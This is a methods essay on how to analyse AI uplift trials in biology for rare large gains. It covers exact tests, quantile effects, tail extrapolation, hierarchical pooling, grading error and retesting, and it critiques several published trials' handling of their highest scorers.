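An analyst can subtract a prediction based on covariates from every participant's score before running the test. The prediction is the same whether or not the person has the AI, so it cancels out of the individual effect:

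[Y(1) − prediction] − [Y(0) − prediction] = Y(1) − Y(0)

Subtracting each participant's predicted score from their actual score helps most when the AI raises weak participants to the level of strong ones. Suppose a novice with a predicted score of 20 uses the AI and scores 60, and an expert in the control arm with a predicted score of 55 also scores 60. Their raw scores are tied, but after subtraction the novice has 40 and the expert has 5.

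Du and Li show that the test remains valid however poor the predictions are, if the analyst fixes the prediction rule in advance or trains it on other people's data. A rule from an earlier trial qualifies if it is left unchanged. Without one, the analyst can train a model on half of the participants, run the test on the other half, then swap the halves and correct for running two tests. Ordinary cross-fitting does not guarantee exact validity if everyone then enters a single test, because the predictions would depend on the assignments and scores of other people in that test.

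Better predictions don't always raise the lower limits for the largest gains. Du and Li analyzed 1,100 participants whom an experiment had randomly assigned to vocabulary or mathematics training. Subtracting each person's vocabulary pretest score raised the 90 percent lower limit for the median gain from −3 points to −1, but lowered the limit for the largest gain from 3 points to 2. When they used all 2,200 participants and split the sample to train a better prediction, the correction for two tests canceled part of the benefit.

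Researchers can also use covariates in the trial's design. Su and Li (2022), in *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies*, extend the method to stratified trials. The extended method ranks participants only against others in the same stratum, so a strong novice can rank highly without outscoring experts. With few participants, stratifying on a skill test is often simpler than training a model.

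### Extrapolating a heavy tail

All the methods so far stop at the highest observed score. To estimate a quantile beyond it, an analyst must assume a shape for the tail. The usual assumption for heavy tails is that scores above some cutoff u follow a Pareto distribution:

P(Y > y | Y > u) = (u/y)^(1/ξ)

Larger values of ξ mean a heavier tail. The Hill estimator calculates ξ from the k highest scores, using the next-highest score as the cutoff:

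ξ̂ = average of ln(score / cutoff) over the k highest scores

Suppose the outcome has no upper limit and the 11 highest scores in an AI arm of 100 are 50, 52, 55, 59, 64, 70, 78, 90, 110, 150 and 280. With k = 10, the cutoff is 50 and ξ̂ = 0.55. The estimated score that only a share p of people would exceed is

cutoff × (k / np)^ξ̂

For the 99.9th percentile, p is 0.001 and the estimate is 50 × 100^0.55, or about 640, which is more than twice the highest score in the data.

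The standard error of ξ̂ is roughly ξ̂/√k, or 0.17 here, which gives a 95 percent interval for ξ of 0.21 to 0.90. Across that interval, the 99.9th percentile ranges from about 130 to 3,100. With ten scores, this range is only approximate.

A higher cutoff makes the estimate noisier because it leaves fewer scores, while a lower one includes ordinary participants whose scores provide little information about the tail. Analysts usually calculate ξ̂ for a range of cutoffs and look for a stretch where it stays stable. Covariates restrict the choice further. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (2026) fits quantiles that depend on covariates, and warns that the cutoff can't go to the very top of the sample because the fits become unreliable there.

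Victor Chernozhukov developed a theory for extreme quantiles in regression in 2005, and Yichong Zhang extended it to treatment effects in 2018. According to Li and Castro-Camilo, when a quantile was too extreme for the normal approximation, Zhang used a bootstrap that draws samples smaller than the original. Even this bootstrap becomes unreliable when very few participants lie beyond the quantile.

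*Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021), by Deuber and colleagues, extrapolates each arm's quantile with a Hill estimator and subtracts one from the other. The method weights participants to correct for differences between the groups, which matters mainly when people choose their own treatment. In a trial where everyone has the same chance of getting the AI, the true weights are equal, so the method reduces to the ordinary Hill estimator in each arm.

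The sensitivity to an added constant that Yu and colleagues describe can be large. Adding 100 to every score in the example lowers ξ̂ from 0.55 to 0.25. Subtracting the 100 again then gives an estimated 99.9th percentile of about 375 instead of 640. Their own method extrapolates from differences between quantiles, so the constant cancels.

Rubric scores don't fit the Pareto model because they have a maximum. In extreme value theory, ξ is positive for heavy tails, zero for light ones and negative for bounded ones. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of numbers above 1, so it is always positive, even when the tail is bounded. For example, if the six highest scores in an AI arm of 100 are 55, 68, 75, 80, 85 and 92 on a 100-point rubric, the estimated 99.9th percentile with k = 5 is 233 points.

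The Pareto model also fits poorly if there is a separate group of transformed participants, even on an uncapped scale, because it describes a smooth decline and model B produces a gap followed by a cluster. Extrapolation is worth trying only when the outcome is uncapped, such as earnings or output, each arm has several hundred people, and the question is about levels that nobody in the trial reached.

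### Pooling tasks or trials with a Bayesian model

A trial with several tasks, or a series of similar trials, contains more information than any one comparison. A Bayesian hierarchical model shares it between them. *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2015), which combined seven randomized experiments, builds on a model that Donald Rubin published in 1981. In it, the estimated effect for task k varies around a true effect, and the true effects vary around a common mean:

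estimate for task k ~ Normal(true effect for task k, standard error²)

true effect for task k ~ Normal(common mean, σ²)

If the common mean and σ are known, the model's estimate for a task is a weighted average of the task's own estimate and the common mean. The weight on the task's own estimate is σ² / (σ² + standard error²).

Suppose the AI raises the crossing rate on one task by an estimated 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 6, and the common mean is 2 points. If σ is 3, the weight is 0.2 and the model's estimate is 4 points. If σ is 10, the weight is 0.74 and the estimate is 9.4 points. A handful of tasks can't determine σ precisely, so the prior for σ largely determines how far the model pulls this task's estimate toward the common mean.

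Pooling improves estimates on average by pulling unusual results toward the rest, which is a serious weakness when the aim is to find an exception. If the AI transforms performance on only one task, the model will understate the effect on that task. Modeling the task effects with a shared distribution that has heavier tails than the normal reduces this pull on outliers.

The normal model also suits average effects better than rare crossings, because the estimated standard error is zero when nobody crosses. A model for counts avoids this problem, but its results still depend on the prior. The next table shows what two priors imply about the true crossing rate. Under the flat prior, every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The skeptical prior has a mean of 0.5 percent and carries about as much weight as data on 200 people.

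| Prior | Data | Average estimate of the rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 of 12 cross | 7.1% | 51% |
| Flat | 5 of 100 cross | 5.9% | 61% |
| Skeptical | 0 of 12 cross | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| Skeptical | 5 of 100 cross | 2.0% | under 1% |

The analysis estimates a sizable group of crossers from a pilot in which nobody crossed if it uses the flat prior, and it nearly rules out a 5 percent crossing rate in a trial where exactly 5 percent of people crossed if it uses the skeptical prior.

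Past experiments can supply a less arbitrary prior. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) estimates how much effects varied across earlier experiments and uses that as the prior for the next one. *Slamming the sham* (2019) recommends a multilevel model as the default for repeated controlled experiments. Both approaches assume that the new experiment resembles the old ones. A prior from trials of older, weaker AI models would pull the estimate for a new model down, which is the wrong direction to err in a safety assessment.

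Analysts who use a hierarchical model should fix the prior before unblinding, show the results under at least one skeptical and one open-minded alternative prior, and report the exact unpooled results alongside these. If each participant attempts several tasks, analysts should also include a term for each person's overall ability, because otherwise the model would treat one strong participant's successes as independent.

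The next table matches each method to the outcome and the size of the trial. The trial sizes for randomization inference and extreme value methods are rough judgments.

| Outcome scale | People per arm | Method | What it gives | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, or a threshold on any ordered scale | Any | Fisher's test | Whether the AI changed who crosses | Fair lottery |
| Pass/fail, or a threshold on any ordered scale | Any | Exact intervals, Barnard's test | A range for each rate, and a more powerful comparison | Participants are random draws from a population |
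| Any ordered scale, ideally finely graded | 7 for the median, 86 for the 95th percentile | Order-statistic intervals | A range for the quantile effect | Participants are random draws from a population |
| Numerical scores with few ties | About 8 if most people gain a lot, 100 or more if few do | Randomization inference | The minimum number of AI users who gained more than a set amount | Fair lottery |
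| Uncapped and heavy-tailed | 300 or more | Extreme value methods | Quantiles beyond the highest score | Pareto tail in both arms |
| Any, with several similar tasks or trials | Any | Bayesian hierarchical model | Estimates that share information between tasks | The tasks are comparable and the prior is reasonable |

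## Checking that large gains are real, and reporting them

An exact test can show that chance assignment is an unlikely reason for the AI arm having more high scorers, but it can't show what produced each high score. A participant can also cross the concern level through luck on one task, a grader's mistake, expertise that screening missed, or help that the rules forbid. Random assignment balances these between the arms on average, but not reliably when only a few people cross. For example, if two experts passed screening as novices, there is a 25 percent chance that both are in the AI arm.

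### Grading error

The table shows how random grading errors of different sizes affect the invented trial, in which unaided scores average 30 with a standard deviation of 10 and model B adds 50 points to a random 6 percent of people. The errors are assumed to be equally large in both arms. Reliability is the share of the variance in recorded scores that comes from real differences between participants, and the table gives it for the control arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum reliability such as 0.70.

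| Reliability | Standard deviation of errors | Controls above 70 | AI users above 70 | Quantile effect at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 in 32,000 | 5.0% | 23.9 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 1 in 2,400 | 4.8% | 19.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 in 430 | 4.8% | 15.5 |

The errors widen both distributions, which makes some controls appear to cross the threshold when they have not and shrinks the quantile effect. They do not bias the difference in means. Su (2026) likewise notes, in *Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable*, that random error in the outcome leaves the slopes of a linear regression unbiased but distorts quantiles.

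Measurement error barely changes the share of AI users who score above 70, because the errors in each direction nearly cancel. At a reliability of 0.7, about a tenth of the people whose true score is above 70 score below it, and about 6 percent of those who score above 70 have a true score below it.

A single grading error can change whether a difference in pass rates is statistically significant. Heng and Shaw (2022), in *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments*, define a trial's "warning accuracy" as the grading accuracy above which errors cannot have changed its conclusion. If 6 of 100 AI users and none of 100 controls pass, Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.03. If one of the six should have failed, the correct p-value is 0.06. That one error among 200 people removes significance at the 5 percent level, so the warning accuracy is 99.5 percent.

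### Errors that differ between the arms

Grading error is more dangerous when it differs between the arms. Suppose the AI has no effect, but the grading errors have a standard deviation of 5 for controls and 12 for AI users, perhaps because fluent writing impresses graders in some answers and hides good content in others. The quantile effect is then zero at the median, 7 points at the 95th percentile and 10 at the 99th, which looks like a rare large gain. A loss of 7 points at the 5th percentile is one warning sign, because model B would not cause it, but a scale with a floor could hide that loss.

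If graders instead give every AI-assisted answer 5 extra points, the false effect is 5 points at every rank. In a population where unaided scores average 65, that would raise the share scoring above 70 from 31 to 50 percent.

Three studies give good reason to suspect such a bonus. OpenAI found that participants with model access wrote longer answers with more relevant details, but it could not tell whether they knew more or had only written more down. In a caption-writing experiment, *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) estimated that another 100 characters raised the scores given by human graders by 1 point and those given by ChatGPT by 0.5. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between essay length and human scores in a dataset where graders gave each essay one overall mark.

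Longer answers may deserve higher scores, though. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested six AI judges that used a rubric. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But one set of writers produced answers 2.3 times as long as another's, and the two sets' average scores were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868). The judges gave higher scores to answers that covered more of the rubric, and those answers tended to be longer. Analysts should therefore not adjust the trial's results for length, because doing so would remove real gains along with any bias.

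A better check is to test the graders directly. Experimenters can have an AI rewrite some control answers to be longer and more fluent without adding content, then mix the rewrites in with the other answers. If the rewrites score higher than the originals, the difference is an estimate of how much the graders reward style.

Heng and Shaw warn that blinding graders doesn't remove every difference between the arms, because a treatment can make an outcome easier to detect. In a large trial, a drug appeared to prevent prostate cancer but increase high-grade cases, and follow-up studies suggested that misclassification might explain the increase. Similarly, graders could find a correct step more easily in an AI-assisted answer that labels every step.

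### Blinded double grading

The guidelines recommend that graders have no other role in the study and see the answers in random order, with identifying details removed. Two such graders should score every answer without seeing each other's marks. If their errors are independent, averaging their scores halves the error variance, which raises a reliability of 0.70 for one grader to 0.82 for the average.

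Analysts can also estimate the grading error from disagreements between graders, and they should do this separately for each arm. If the graders' errors are independent and they are equally strict on average, half the mean squared difference between their scores estimates the error variance of one grader. In the example with unequal errors, the mean squared difference would be 50 among controls and 288 among AI users, which would reveal the difference in error.

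Graders who share a liking for fluent prose will agree with each other, so double grading can't detect that bias. Graders whose scores agree closely can also still disagree about which participants cross the concern level. On 20 handwritten exams, *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between the AI's total scores and a human's, but the AI gave 0.68 marks more on average. The disagreement matters most for students near a grade boundary. A third person should therefore review every score close to the concern level, in every arm.

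### Several tasks per person

Even perfect grading can't show whether a high scorer could succeed again. A 5 percent crossing rate on one task could mean that the same 5 percent of people always succeed with the AI, or that everyone has a 5 percent chance each time. The table gives the expected numbers for 100 AI users.

| Result | Same 5 people always succeed | Everyone has a 5% chance each time |
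|---|---|---|
| Cross on the first task | 5 | 5 |
| Cross on both of two tasks | 5 | 0.25 |
| Cross at least once in ten tasks | 5 | 40 |

Success that comes from luck can still lead to harm. If attempts take little time or money and people can tell when they have succeeded, a 5 percent chance for everyone may be the more dangerous case.

Two tasks of similar difficulty are enough to estimate how much of the variation is stable. Suppose 5 of 100 AI users cross on each task, and three people cross on both:

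- share who cross on both = 0.03
- share expected if the tasks were unrelated = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025
- variance from stable differences between people = 0.03 − 0.0025 = 0.0275
- total variance of crossing on one task = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- stable share = 0.0275 / 0.0475 = 58 percent

The other 42 percent is luck, including grading error. If success on one task were unrelated to success on the other, three or more people would cross on both in only about 1 in 1,700 trials. The 58 percent figure is much less certain, because it would be 37 percent if two people had crossed on both tasks instead of three.

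Stable differences can come from prior expertise as well as from the AI, so the control arm should do the same tasks. The guidelines also caution that a single coding task can't represent programming competence. The number of tasks per person varies across trials. Each participant in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had five laboratory tasks, while most people in Zhang and colleagues' larger cohort completed one.

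### A fresh task for the highest scorers

When several tasks for everyone would cost too much, experimenters can give a new task to the highest scorers only. Their scores will usually fall, because people who come out on top tend to have been lucky as well as able. This is regression to the mean. If the two tasks have the same mean and spread,

expected new score = group mean + r × (first score − group mean)

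where r is the correlation between scores on the two tasks. (*Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives the version for unequal spreads, which multiplies r by the ratio of the two standard deviations.)

Suppose r is 0.6 for people working without AI, and the top 5 percent of the AI arm do a second task with the same model.

| What the AI does | Average first score of the top 5% | Expected average on the fresh task |
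|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 points for everyone (model A) | 54 | 45 |
| Adds 50 points for the same 6% of people each time | 83 | 82 |
| Adds 50 points for a new random 6% each time | 83 | 35 |

Five people are enough to distinguish an average of 82 from one of 35.

The expected fall depends on the choice of group, as *Scientific Misunderstanding* notes of regression to the mean in general. The people the AI reliably helps are expected to fall toward their own group's average of 80. An analyst who applied the formula to the whole AI arm, which has a mean of 33 and a correlation of 0.83, would predict 75 instead of 82.

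The highest-scoring control participants should take the fresh task too. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends using control-group data to show how far extreme scores move without intervention. Experimenters should plan the retest before the trial and report it separately, because giving selected participants a second chance would bias the main comparison.

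Giving participants another task without the AI can help identify hidden experts. Someone who still scores 80 either had the skill already or learned it during the trial, and records of their education and work may show which.

### What transcripts can add

Chat logs can show how a participant reached a high score. Before reading them, experts should write down the decisive steps that separate the crossers from people who nearly succeeded, then check where each step first appears. If the AI proposed it, that is evidence of a real gain from the AI. If it was in the participant's first prompt, it is more likely that they already knew it. If it appears only in the final answer, the participant may have worked it out alone, found it online or received forbidden help. Search histories and screen recordings can help distinguish these possibilities.

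A transcript can't show what the person would have done without the AI, since they might have found the same step by searching. The control arm provides evidence on this because it shows how often people reach the step without AI.

Analysts should not exclude participants from the main analysis because of their transcripts. Controls have no chat logs, so excluding suspected experts on that basis would remove them only from the AI arm. Analysts can instead report the full count of crossers and note how many included the step in their first prompt.

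### Many comparisons

A trial with five tasks and four thresholds has 20 comparisons. If the AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one had p < 0.05 would be 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction lowers this chance to below 5 percent by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

That protection makes rare gains very hard to detect, such as when 5 percent of AI users and no controls truly cross in a trial with 100 people per arm.

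| Two-sided significance level | Crossings needed in the AI arm, with none among controls | Chance of reaching that number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 38% |
| 0.005 | 9 | 6% |
| 0.0025 (Bonferroni for 20 tests) | 10 | 3% |

In *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, Greenland and Hofman (2019) argue that Bonferroni correction makes sense only when real effects are very unlikely beforehand and false positives do far more harm than false negatives. They also reject never correcting, which they say is very likely to mislead in exploratory work. In *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, Rovetta (2026) would correct only across tests that contribute to the same conclusion.

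For most uplift trials, it is best to name one main comparison in advance, usually the crossing rate at one threshold, and test it without correcting for multiple comparisons. A simultaneous band can cover the full curve of quantile effects. Other comparisons can be used to identify results for follow-up, as long as the report lists all of them.

If several thresholds are equally important, analysts can use a minP adjustment. They randomly reassign the arm labels many times and record the smallest p-value across all thresholds each time. The adjusted p-value is the share of reassignments in which that smallest p-value is at least as small as the observed one. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* applies this method when researchers try several analyses of one question. The adjustment raises p-values only slightly when the tests overlap. If the same six AI users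 are the only people to exceed 60, 65 and 70 points, the adjusted p-value stays at 0.03, whereas Bonferroni would triple it to 0.09.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

OpenAI argues that when a trial serves as a warning system, false negatives may be much worse than false positives, whereas many standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives. Drug regulators take a similar view of side effects. The US FDA's guidance on statistics for clinical trials accepts corrections for multiple safety tests but (it notes) missing a real effect is "usually of more concern." To show that a drug has no unacceptable harms, the FDA prefers confidence intervals to tests because they show how imprecise estimates of rare events are.

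The guidelines take the stricter position, with a significance level of p < 0.005. They argue that early studies set precedents, that researchers in a young field have many ways to analyze their data, and that deployment decisions depend on the results. They would relax the level for direct replications and very large preregistered trials. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) also objects to replacing significance tests with cost calculations, because expected utility theory, which underlies them, has known weaknesses. It treats minimizing false positives as a reasonable aim in itself.

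A loss function makes the disagreement explicit by giving each mistake a cost. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) states the standard rule for approving a production process. Applied to an AI model, it is to restrict the model if

probability of danger > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If a missed danger costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 5 percent.

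Suppose experts initially give a 10 percent chance that the AI takes 5 percent of people past the concern level, and a 90 percent chance that it takes only 0.5 percent. The trial has 100 people per arm, and nobody in the control arm passes the concern level.

| AI users who cross | Fisher's two-sided p-value | Probability that the true rate is 5% | Restrict if a missed danger costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
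| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 920 false alarms |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1% | 88 false alarms |
| 2 | 0.50 | 11% | 8 false alarms |
| 3 | 0.25 | 56% | 0.8 false alarms |
| 6 | 0.03 | 99.9% | under 0.01 false alarms |

With a cost ratio of 20, two crossers would justify restricting the model, even though the result is far from significant. But if the experts had started from a 1 percent chance of danger, two crossers would justify it only at a cost ratio above 92. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, emphasizes how sensitive the best choice is to such estimated inputs. She proposes instead testing at several significance levels and attaching a different decision to each.

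That suits uplift trials well, because a company can respond to weak evidence without claiming to have proved anything. It might retest and add temporary safeguards after two crossers, but still require p < 0.005 before publishing a claim that the AI caused the gains. Rovetta recommends describing the losses fully before the analysis. The people who set the losses should include some who would be harmed if a danger were missed.

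### A model report

The following report describes an invented trial of model B.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participants | 200 adult volunteers without relevant training, 100 per arm, recruited through universities |
| Conditions | One fixed model version plus internet search, against internet search alone; eight hours |
| Scores above 70, the threshold fixed in advance | 6 of 100 with the AI (exact 95% interval 2.2 to 12.6%); 0 of 100 without it (0 to 3.6%) |
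| Unadjusted difference | 6.0 percentage points, standard error 2.4; Fisher's two-sided p = 0.03 |
| Adjusted difference | 5.8 points, standard error 2.3, using one frozen prediction score |
| Distributions | Both curves plotted with 95% simultaneous bands; 95th percentile 72 with the AI and 46 without, a difference of 26 points (95% interval −9 to 50) |
| Smallest rate the trial could have ruled out | 3.0%, if none of the 100 AI users had crossed (one-sided 95% limit) |
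| Grading | Two blinded graders per answer; similar error variance in both arms; no bonus for rewritten control answers |
| Fresh task | Five of the six crossers crossed again; none of the top six controls did |
| Transcripts | The AI proposed the decisive step for five crossers; one included it in the first prompt |
| Other comparisons | 12, all listed with exact p-values and marked as planned or unplanned |
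| Decision rule | Costs of error and planned responses, dated before unblinding |

Every report should state the smallest crossing rate the trial could have ruled out, especially when nobody crosses the threshold, because a small trial can find "no significant uplift" even when the true crossing rate is high.

The report should describe the trial conditions in as much detail as security allows. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that the documents developers publish with a model often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. If the report can't describe the task publicly, it can still give the time limit, the kind of answer required and what the threshold means.

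The guidelines also provide a one-sentence template for the main finding, which for this trial would read: "Among adult volunteers without relevant training, assignment to the AI raised the share scoring above 70 by an estimated 6 percentage points (95 percent interval 1 to 12, by Newcombe's score method), compared with internet search alone, over eight hours; generalization to other people, tasks or models requires additional evidence." The same limits apply when a trial finds no gain. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes.

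## What published uplift trials show about their highest scorers

Most published trials of AI assistance in biology report an average or a success rate as their main result. Several also report results for the best performers, such as how many people passed a threshold, how the top half scored or how good the best plan was. The AI arms in these trials had between 5 and 77 people, so none could reliably detect gains limited to 1 percent of users.

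### Scores above a threshold

OpenAI published an early trial of GPT-4 in January 2024 that is now mainly of historical interest. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use GPT-4 and the internet and the other half to use only the internet, making four groups of 25. Participants had five hours for five written tasks, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 10.

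The experts' average gain (0.88 points) was larger than the students' (0.25), but the difference may not be due to expertise. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while the students used the standard version.

To judge whether the gains mattered in practice, OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 on each task, then repeated the analysis with thresholds of 7, 9 and 10. Only a score of 10 meant complete success. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but none of the differences was significant in Barnard's exact tests. The results at 7 were similar. Very few people scored 9 or 10 except on one task, so the comparisons at those thresholds were the least informative.

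With groups of 25, a trial can detect only very large differences in how many people cross a threshold. Fisher's test would again be significant only with at least six crossings in one group against none in the other, and a Bonferroni correction for 50 comparisons (five outcome measures, five tasks and two cohorts) would raise that to ten. If GPT-4 had greatly improved the scores of a random 5 percent of users, a group of 25 would still have had a 28 percent chance of including none of them.

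OpenAI also counted how many of the five tasks each person completed at or above the threshold, and compared the groups' averages. At thresholds of 7 and 8, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by what OpenAI called a moderately large amount, but the increase was not statistically significant. The full distribution of these counts would be more useful than the average. An average of one task per person could mean that everyone reached the threshold once, perhaps on the easiest task, or that a fifth of people reached it on all five, which would point to a small and reliably capable group. OpenAI released its raw data, so other analysts could check the distribution.

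Under the scoring rules, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so one correct suggestion from GPT-4 could raise a score by several points. On a scale like this, a large quantile effect does not necessarily mean that the AI supplied most of the answer.

### How far novices got in the laboratory

Written answers don't show whether people can do the work. In Active Site's eight-week trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 4 of 77 novices completed the core sequence of three laboratory tasks with AI, and 5 of 76 did so with only the internet. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −9.9 to 6.9. This result is compatible with AI raising the completion rate by 5 percentage points.

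For four of the trial's five tasks, Active Site also reported how many people reached an intermediate milestone. The table compares these rates with the full success rates. Tasks 2, 3 and 4 make up the core sequence.

| Task | Milestone, AI | Milestone, control | Success, AI | Success, control | Difference in success, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
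| 2 | 75% | 64% | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| 3 | 29% | 24% | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| 4 | 13% | 13% | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| 5 | 18% | 9% | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

On task 3, the AI arm was 5 points ahead at the milestone but 3 points behind at full success. An AI model that helps people get started but not finish would produce this pattern, although chance could easily produce it too. The participants' chat logs give some support to the first explanation, because the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for task 2 but often recommended the wrong materials for task 3.

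On task 4, more people succeeded than reached the milestone (14 versus 10 in the AI arm), so the milestone was not simply an easier level of the same task. Active Site lowered the success threshold after the trial, which may partly explain this. Comparing the arms at several levels of achievement works best when each level is harder than the one before.

To use more of the data on partial progress, Active Site divided tasks 2 to 5 into smaller steps and fitted an ordinal regression for each task. The regression assumes that AI access multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same factor. The estimated probability that this factor was above 1 ranged from 81 to 96 percent across the four tasks. The assumption suits AI that helps people a little at every step. If the AI instead took a few people from the last steps to completion, the single factor would blend that gain with the lack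 of change at earlier steps. Detecting rare large gains therefore requires comparing the arms separately at each step. The AI arm did worse at only one step, the final completion of task 3.

### What the pooled estimate could hide

Because few people completed the harder tasks, Active Site also pooled the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian hierarchical model. The model estimated that AI access would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent credible interval, 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers concluded that the average benefit was probably modest and that effects above about 2.6-fold were unlikely.

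The pooled model allows for differences in skill between participants but assumes that, on any one task, AI raises everyone's log-odds of success by the same amount. It therefore can't distinguish a small benefit for everyone from a large benefit for a few. If AI enabled a random 5 percent of people to complete every task and did nothing for the rest, success on task 4 would rise from 12 to 16 percent, a ratio of about 1.4, which is almost the same as the pooled estimate.

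The core sequence provides some evidence against that possibility. If AI enabled 5 percent of people to do everything, the completion rate would rise from 6.6 to about 11 percent, and roughly nine of the 77 people with AI should have finished. Four or fewer would finish in about 6 percent of such trials. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the control arm's rate as exactly known.

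The people who completed the core sequence seem to have been generally capable or persistent, with or without AI. Participants could attempt task 4 only after succeeding at task 2, so completing tasks 3 and 4 meant completing the whole sequence. Four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm completed both tasks, compared with about two expected in each arm if success on one were unrelated to success on the other. An overlap as large as the one in the control arm would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Attendance explains part of the overlap, because people who left early usually failed both tasks.

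### Averages over the top half

The trial with the largest reported gains used problems that participants could solve at a computer. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, including multiple-choice questions, short answers and long coding tasks. They reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). However, the interval is for an odds ratio, and 4.16 appears to be one too. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to just over 17 percent with it, a ratio of about 3.4.

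Alongside the average for everyone, the researchers plotted an upper-tail mean, the average for the top 50 percent of performers in each group. Half of a group is too broad to reveal large gains by a few people. In the invented trial, the mean of the top half rises by 3.0 points with model A, which helps everyone a little, and by 5.5 points with model B, which helps a few people a lot. The mean of the top 5 percent separates the models far better, rising by 3.0 points with model A and 32.4 with model B. A plot of every participant's score would be more informative, especially with so few participants.

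The assignment was only partly random. Ten participants without a science background did the written problems over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. They took each new problem from whichever set had the fewest completed tasks. Alternating lets people be compared with themselves, but something a participant learned from the AI could help on the next unaided problem. Because the order was not randomized, randomization inference has no known set of alternative assignments to use. About two people attempted each question in most of the written sets, so the scores on any one question are weak evidence of who was exceptional. If 5 percent of people could make very large gains, a group of ten would have a 60 percent chance of including none of them.

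The researchers randomly assigned the 47 people with science backgrounds who worked on the coding tasks. The largest gap in the study was on one of these coding tasks, where the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without it. About 15 people did each coding task. If the scoring was pass/fail, those averages would mean 7 of 9 people passed with AI and 1 of 6 passed without it. The exact 95 percent intervals for the pass rates would then be 40 to 97 percent with AI and 0.4 to 64 percent without it, and a two-sided Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.04. Because this was the most extreme result of ten tasks, the difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

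Not every task showed a gain from AI. On a long virology problem, the average score was 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which may have removed much of the AI's advantage in finding information.

The results also suggest that many participants could have scored higher with the same models. On one set of molecular biology questions, people with AI averaged 0.253 while AI models alone scored 0.492, so someone who copied the best model's answers would have done much better than the average participant. A few skilled AI users could therefore have large gains that a trial of ordinary novices would miss. But on the most open-ended set, participants with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211, so human contributions sometimes helped.

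### Ten people watched closely

In a small trial, researchers can observe each participant in detail. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave five of them OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five only the internet. Everyone had two attempts at a common three-day procedure.

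On the first attempt, three of five people with AI finished, compared with one of five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had finished. Laboratory tests then confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without it. The size of the apparent benefit depends on the definition of success, but the difference is far from significant under all three (Fisher's two-sided p is 0.52 for the first attempt and 1 for the other two). With five people per arm, p falls below 0.05 only if at least four people succeed in one arm and none in the other, or five in one and one in the other.

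Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical power. They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They recommend recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and treating observations of how people use the AI as a main result.

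Close observation revealed problems that a success rate would not show and that can help explain why a particular person succeeded or failed. In preliminary sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Volunteers also found o1's answers so long that reading them slowed the work.

The argument against testing is less convincing. Fisher's test doesn't require participants to be alike, because it relies only on the random assignment. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them, which the researchers also favor. Description alone also can't show how often people would have succeeded without AI. That was especially hard to determine in this pilot, because an expert briefly helped participants who got stuck.

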